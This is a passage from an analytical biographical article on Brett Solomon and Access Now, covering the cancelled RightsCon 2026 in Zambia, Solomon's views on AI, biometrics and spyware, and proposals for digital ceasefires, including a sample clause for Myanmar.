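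The declaration treats this as a question of rights, so it rests on a duty not to discriminate, which most governments have already accepted in treaties. A company, by contrast, can put whatever it likes in its ethics code. But a declaration by campaign groups doesn't bind anyone, so its value depends on whether governments and companies act on it. Access Now calls it a "landmark" on its programme page but doesn't name any law or company policy that changed because of it, which makes it an output in the terms of Solomon's memo.

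#KeepItOn has a better claim to be an outcome of the summit, because it still exists and still campaigns ten years later. Its members might have found each other anyway, but a coalition covering this many countries would have been harder to start by email.

### Lusaka, 2026

Solomon no longer ran RightsCon by the time it reached Taipei. RightsCon's director, Nikki Gladstone, announced in *Meet Alejandro Mayoral Baños* (2024) that Mayoral Baños had taken over as Access Now's executive director. In 2023, while Solomon was still in charge, Access Now had promised to bring the summit back to Africa. His successors prepared the fourteenth summit for Lusaka, Zambia, from 5 to 8 May 2026. They made three visits before the event and signed a public agreement with Zambia's technology ministry.

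Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) describes how the summit was cancelled. On 26 April the government endorsed the summit in a press release. The next day, the technology ministry phoned to say that Chinese diplomats were pressing the government because Taiwanese activists planned to attend. China claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to its taking part in international events. Soon afterwards, immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the summit was off. State media announced a "postponement" at 9:33 p.m. on 28 April, and Access Now cancelled the event the following day.

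The ministry gave its first written explanation by WhatsApp on 29 April, saying the government needed "comprehensive disclosure" of the themes to make sure they fitted Zambia's "national values". Access Now says officials had already received the programme. It also says several sources told it informally that the government really wanted the organisers to moderate certain topics and exclude Taiwanese participants, even online. Access Now refused.

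At that point, the organisers expected about 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. Access Now's *RightsCon Continues* (2026) later put the figure at more than 5,000, which matches the target in the sponsor pack.

### Was it China?

The most direct evidence of Chinese pressure is the phone call, which Gladstone told Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia*, she took herself. It is still second-hand, since a Zambian official was describing what Chinese diplomats wanted. According to Tech Policy Press, the Zambian news site News Diggers! also cited "well-placed sources" who said the Taiwanese delegates were the reason. News Diggers! published this a day before Access Now's detailed statement, though its sources could have heard the story from the organisers. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to questions, Satter (2026) reported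 for Reuters in *Advocacy group Access Now says major human rights conference was canceled*.

In late May Thabo Kawana, a senior official at Zambia's information ministry, went part of the way towards confirming it. He told Heard (2026), in *RightsCon*, that "diplomatic sensitivities that emerged shortly before the event" had played a role, but denied that outside pressure drives Zambia's decisions.

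China had the means to put pressure on Zambia. It is Zambia's largest official creditor, owed $5.7 billion, and a Chinese company had agreed in April to invest $1.5 billion in electricity, according to Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia's Decision*. A $30 million Chinese grant had also paid for the conference centre. This doesn't prove that China threatened Zambia, but it explains why Zambia might give way without a threat.

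The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa told Heard that China was an "excuse". Parliament, next door to the summit venue, was due to consider at least 70 bills during the summit, some of them repressive. Thousands of human rights activists would have been there to denounce them, three months before a general election. Just Security reports that the government had also been restricting rallies and that police had repeatedly arrested a prominent investigative journalist.

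This gives the government a good motive, but it doesn't explain the timing. Officials knew about the election when they endorsed the summit on 26 April, so something else probably changed their minds within two days. An earlier event also points towards China. In 2025 Zambia hosted the Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum, a smaller event on similar subjects, with government support. Gbenga Sesan, whose organisation Paradigm Initiative helped prepare RightsCon, said the forum had included sessions on lesbian, bisexual and transgender issues, so "national values" is a less convincing reason for stopping RightsCon a year later. Sesan's explanation was that the forum "didn't pose any threat to China".

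The most likely explanation is that Chinese pressure triggered the cancellation and domestic politics made it easier for the government to agree. Li (2026) also connects the two in *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon*.

### After the cancellation

Zambia also lost many of the events of the World Press Freedom Day conference, which UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, had planned to hold in Lusaka the same week. UNESCO moved them online or to Paris, according to CIPESA's *Civic Space in Africa Is Not Only Constrained By Arrests* (2026).

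Access Now decided that it couldn't move more than 550 sessions online in a few days. It surveyed participants instead and received over 1,400 responses. Access Now (2026) reported that only 13% wanted to wait for the next annual summit. It therefore ran a 24-hour online event on 22 and 23 September, with 50 to 65 sessions from the Lusaka schedule. People could pay whatever they liked, including nothing. Access Now also sent staff to other groups' conferences, including in Portugal, Mauritius and Spain, and is planning a RightsCon for 2027.

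Access Now still has to choose where to hold RightsCon. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, said in *GNI Condemns the Postponement of RightsCon 2026 by the Zambian Government* (2026) that it had warned about holding events in countries with poor human rights records. But avoiding those countries would shut out other people. Gladstone told Hendrix that some possible hosts are inaccessible to participants who need visas, while others may be "more amenable to external pressures", and that the organisers didn't have an answer yet.

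## Leaving Access Now, views on AI and surveillance, and digital ceasefires

Solomon announced on 29 February 2024 that he would step down from Access Now. By that summer he would have led it for fifteen years, which he counted as three five-year terms, though few term limits would allow a president to serve that long. In his resignation post for Access Now, he wrote that activists demand "transparency and transition from our political leaders" and that people should expect the same of civil society.

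On 18 July, Access Now (2024) announced that its board had unanimously chosen Alejandro Mayoral Baños, an academic and activist based in Canada who had founded the Indigenous Friends Association. Solomon left the next day. Joe Steele, the chief operating officer, ran the organisation until Mayoral Baños started on 1 October.

Mayoral Baños led alone for fifteen months. In January 2026 Arzu Geybulla, an Azerbaijani journalist who had co-chaired the board when it hired him, became co-executive director. According to Access Now's *Strengthening the foundation* (2026), the board wanted to share the workload and raise more money while funding was shrinking.

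### The 2024 memo on AI

Access Now's *Brett Solomon (Archived Bio)* lists two pieces by Solomon dated 18 July 2024, the day before he left. One is an article on digital ceasefires, and the other is his long memo to the digital rights movement, which contains his fullest argument about AI.

In the memo, Solomon writes that AI "could prove to be as transformative as the internet itself" and will affect every profession, as personal computers did. He wants governments to control it through human-rights law and warns them against "being seduced by the subjectivity of ethics".

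If a city bought software that flags welfare claims as possible fraud, an ethics code might require the software to be fair, but the city would decide whether it was. Under human-rights law, a claimant could go to court, and the city would have to answer whether it had a legal basis and a legitimate aim for searching her records, and whether it searched more than it needed to.

Solomon's next complaint is about data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal information than a task needs. A clinic that books appointments needs a name, a phone number and a time. If it also uses patients' messages to train an AI model, it has a reason to keep them all, because every extra message might improve the model. Solomon thinks the drive to collect more data is inherent in AI models and "fundamentally at odds with human rights". He overstates this a little, since a developer can choose to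 train on material that contains no personal data, but the incentive he describes is real. He adds that models can repeat what they were trained on.

He also argues that AI systems reproduce discrimination while creating "the illusion of 'neutral' decision-making", a concern also raised in the Toronto Declaration. His examples include hiring, predictive policing, border control and facial recognition that assumes everyone is either male or female. He calls attempts to hand nuanced decisions to automated tools "catastrophic". The memo doesn't compare these tools with the people they replaced, who also discriminate, so it can't show that automation made matters worse overall. His point about accountability doesn't depend on that comparison, because a rejected applicant can question a manager about her reasons but gets no reasons to question from a score.

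Solomon had worried about automated decisions before chatbots became popular. On 28 October 2021 he briefed members of the UN Security Council on online hate speech, alongside speakers from Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. It was a closed "Arria-formula" meeting, an informal kind that takes no binding decisions, and was held by video (Security Council Report, *Arria-Formula Meeting on Hate Speech and Social Media*, 2021). According to the text Access Now (2021) published, Solomon told companies that "context-blind automated tools" were removing legitimate posts, often by the people most at risk, because too few humans supervised them. He also asked platforms to make algorithmic recommendations opt-in rather than opt-out. He told governments that international law already prohibits incitement to violence, but that they must not use "hate speech" as an excuse to silence critics.

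### Can human-rights law control companies?

Human-rights treaties mainly bind governments, which is an obvious difficulty for Solomon's plan. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights, but victims usually can't take a company to a human-rights court. The terms are also broad, so two judges could easily disagree about whether the same camera network is "proportionate". Solomon concedes part of this, writing that technology companies "cannot be relied upon to lead a human rights agenda" and that it was perhaps naive to think they could.

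Solomon's answer is to enforce rights through other institutions. He wants governments to pass laws based on human rights, activists to bring more court cases, and investors to pressure companies.

WhatsApp and Apple both sued NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. WhatsApp won a ruling in California in December 2024, relying on computer-hacking law and its own terms of service. The ruling helped protect people's privacy, but it depended on an ordinary national law and a rich plaintiff.

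Solomon has a good reply to the charge of vagueness, because courts have spent decades working out what human-rights terms mean, and nobody does that for a company's ethics code. His reply on enforcement is weaker, because his plan depends on national laws, and therefore on governments that he accuses elsewhere in the memo of abusing the same technologies.

### Digital identity and biometrics

Digital identity programmes give people an electronic ID for services such as banking or healthcare, often tied to a fingerprint or face scan. In 2019 Access Now started the "Why ID?" campaign, which asked governments and their funders to show that a programme was needed before building it. In an open letter, Access Now pointed out that people can't reset their fingerprints the way they can change a stolen password.

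Solomon took the campaign to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, as he explained in Access Now's *Bringing community insights on human rights priorities to world leaders in Davos* (2020). By 2024 he was using much stronger language, warning that the prevailing way of building ID systems might be "the harbinger of the end" for a digital world that respects people's rights, because it puts information about a person's choices and behaviour in one place. He didn't ask for a ban, perhaps because a government could design an ID system that collects much less.

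Solomon called for a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, which identifies people by their faces or other physical features. He believes that some tools are so easy to abuse that no safeguard can make them acceptable. The case for this is fairly strong with facial recognition, because a camera used to find one suspect has to scan everyone who walks past, and a warrant naming the suspect does little to protect the others.

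### From limiting spyware to banning it

Solomon wants to outlaw the sale, distribution and use of commercial spyware, which is software that companies sell, mostly to governments, for secretly reading a target's phone or computer. This is a tougher position than Access Now took earlier under his leadership.

In 2016, Access Now argued in *We can't let governments hack away our human rights* that government hacking should be strictly limited, much as rules limit when police may use force. Its examples included Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist the United Arab Emirates had repeatedly targeted. In *Report calls for presumptive ban on government hacking, adding human rights protections*, Access Now went further and proposed banning all government hacking by default, with room for exceptions.

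At Davos in May 2022, Solomon joined Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and a UN human-rights official in calling for a moratorium on spyware. In Access Now's *As the WEF meets, pressure is on the world's powerbrokers* (2022), he asked for limits on its sale, transfer and use until the law protected people's rights. That September, Access Now and the government of Catalonia launched a declaration with a similar demand, described in Access Now's *Spyware* (2022). Such a moratorium could end once governments had adopted good enough rules, a condition the 2024 memo does not include.

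Solomon doesn't explain what changed his mind, but safeguards are hard to apply to spyware. A target who doesn't know about the hacking can't complain to a judge, and the government that should enforce the rules may also be the customer. Avoiding phone calls offers little protection, because advanced spyware can turn on a phone's camera and microphone, as Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch noted in Axios' *Human rights activists seek moratorium on spyware* (2022).

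The same problem makes a ban difficult. At least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics technology from companies between 2011 and 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and many of them would have to agree to stop. In 2022, when one German spyware company had closed and NSO was reportedly close to collapse, Solomon thought this might be "the start of the industry's end".

In August 2026, Access Now shared a TechCrunch story about an "unprecedented" number of Apple users receiving spyware alerts, though some of the increase could reflect better detection. Governments have been inconsistent in dealing with spyware. A Greek court convicted four people linked to the spyware group Intellexa in February 2026, but their sentences were suspended pending appeal (Rozen, 2026). Two months earlier, the US Treasury had removed three people from its Intellexa-related sanctions lists.

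Solomon's memo doesn't answer the main argument for spyware, that police sometimes need it to investigate serious crimes when suspects use encrypted messages. That argument applies even more strongly to his ceasefire article, which also calls for an international ban on states' use of "targeted surveillance programs." Read literally, the ban could stop police from monitoring a single suspect even with a judge's approval.

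### Climate, weapons and control of AI

The memo calls climate change "the existential challenge of our generation". Solomon asks digital rights groups to work on the technology industry's pollution and energy use, and to protect environmental activists from surveillance. He discusses AI mainly as something that governments, companies and armies use against people, including in autonomous weapons and target selection. He doesn't discuss the possibility of humans losing control of AI systems.

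He may still have considered it. From 2022 to 2025, he and the climate activist Nell Schofield hosted *This Week In Cyberspace*, a podcast that began as a live show on an Australian community radio station. In an episode before the memo, they discussed large AI models that "have the experts spooked" and asked how to prevent consequences worse than the breakdown of democracy. The episode description doesn't specify those consequences. In a 2025 article on digital ceasefires, Solomon again wrote about AI as a source of propaganda and a weapon used by people.

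### The digital ceasefire proposal

The phrase "digital ceasefire" is older than Solomon's 2024 article. Access Now's *Digital Ceasefire* includes an October 2023 appeal for a physical and digital ceasefire in Gaza.

In *We need digital ceasefires to tackle warfare in the digital age*, Solomon (2024) argued that an army can endanger people in a war zone by cutting off the internet, which they use to find shelter, evacuation routes and aid. He proposed adding digital terms to ordinary ceasefire agreements and giving telecommunications the same attention and protection under the laws of war as hospitals. He wanted affected communities to lead the work, with help from the Red Cross and the UN Security Council.

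Solomon is now a non-resident senior research fellow at the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school, where he co-leads its Digital Ceasefire initiative. The centre has been preparing a handbook for mediators, which was due in 2026. According to a recent biography, Cambridge University Press plans to publish his book, *Digital Ceasefire*, in early 2027.

Access Now recorded 74 wartime shutdowns in nine countries in 2023, 103 in 11 countries in 2024 and 114 in 14 countries in 2025. Some of the rise may come from better monitoring.

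In *For True Peace, Ceasefires Must Address Digital Warfare, Too* (2025), Solomon and Betsy Popken, who runs the Berkeley centre, used that June's war between Israel and Iran as their main example. Iran's internet traffic fell by 97%, and a pro-Israel hacking group claimed responsibility for stealing $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. The ceasefire demands did not mention shutdowns or cyberattacks. Solomon and Popken feared that online fighting could continue after a truce and eventually restart the war, though they acknowledged that no digital attack had yet led to a meaningful physical response.

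They also wrote that no ceasefire had ever prohibited attacks on the internet or cutting civilians off from it. The closest they found was a 2022 agreement in Ethiopia to restore "essential services" in Tigray. The Paris Peace Forum's *Toward a Digital Ceasefire* (2026) claims more broadly that no ceasefire or peace agreement addresses the digital side of war. That goes too far, because Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, lists ceasefires in Kenya, Libya, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen that have simple rules on harmful social media use.

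Other peace specialists have addressed the subject. The UN's political and peacebuilding department produced guidance for mediators on cyber operations (UN DPPA, 2024), and Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025) recommends including digital terms in ceasefires and monitoring them.

Supporters of digital ceasefires haven't settled what counts as a breach. The draft definition in Access Now's *Digital ceasefire* (2025) covers violence by military and paramilitary forces against communications infrastructure or through cyber activities. A ministry that orders phone companies to switch off the internet might not be committing "violence", so the definition could miss the shutdowns Solomon most wants to stop. Four months later, at a meeting in Paris, Access Now proposed a definition covering "all digital hostilities". Dewan (2026), in *Toward a Digital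 Ceasefire*, reports that participants worried this was too ambitious.

Propaganda is especially awkward to include in a digital ceasefire. Solomon and Popken want warring parties to restrain inflammatory posts, but a government could use that promise to censor its critics, the danger Solomon had described to the Security Council. A safer rule would cover only material published by the parties, their officials and the accounts they pay for.

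### How a ceasefire clause could work in Myanmar

Myanmar's civil war is a useful test. Access Now counted 95 shutdowns there in 2025 and attributed 76 to the military regime. Dewan describes soldiers cutting phone and internet service during airstrikes, which left villagers unable to warn each other. A clause for Myanmar might contain these terms:

- No party may cut or slow phone or internet service in the areas the agreement covers, or order a company to do so.
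- If service fails for any reason, whoever controls the area must let repair crews in and help restore it within 72 hours.
- No party may hack hospitals, banks or communications networks, or direct anyone else to.
- Phone companies must give independent monitors their records of any outage lasting more than an hour.

If a town goes offline at five in the morning, monitors can see from network measurements that traffic has stopped, but the cause could be a government order, a damaged tower or a lack of fuel for generators. An order is the most likely explanation if every company's service stops at the same moment while the power stays on. Company records could confirm it, but the regime might stop companies from handing them over.

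The repair rule avoids much of this problem. Monitors can check whether the town is back online after 72 hours, or whether soldiers turned away a repair crew, without knowing who caused the outage. The Tigray agreement also promised to restore services, although it didn't specifically mention the internet. A regime could still cut the connection for a few hours during an airstrike and restore it before the deadline, so the clause would also need the ban on shutdowns.

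The hacking rule is much harder to enforce. Investigators can take months or years to establish who carried out a cyberattack, while a ceasefire may collapse in days. Either side could use sympathetic hackers and deny responsibility, or quietly break into the other's networks during the truce and wait. Technology companies often have the best evidence, but Dewan notes that they risk retaliation if they accuse a government. Participants in Paris suggested an independent monitoring body that could receive companies' data. That would help, but it probably wouldn't identify attackers quickly enough.

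A ceasefire agreement should state that a suspected cyberattack doesn't entitle either side to resume shooting. Dewan discusses a separate digital agreement, which would keep digital breaches apart from military ones but take much more work to negotiate. Solomon's preferred annex could include the same protection. The annex might still overload a fragile deal, and people under bombardment understandably care more about stopping the bombs.

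A satellite internet company such as Starlink could disconnect a region without breaking an agreement between the warring parties, because the company hasn't signed it. Solomon and Popken therefore want technology companies to take part in negotiations, though Access Now's *Toward a digital ceasefire* (2024) accepts that only governments and warring parties can decide how hostilities end.

At least one party to the talks must also want the clause. In Myanmar, armed groups have a reason to demand working phones if the military is bombing villages where their supporters live. In the war between Israel and Iran, Solomon and Popken thought Iran had probably disconnected its own population, partly to limit Israeli cyberattacks. Israel had much less reason to bargain for Iranians' access to WhatsApp, and the Iranians who lost it took no part in the talks.
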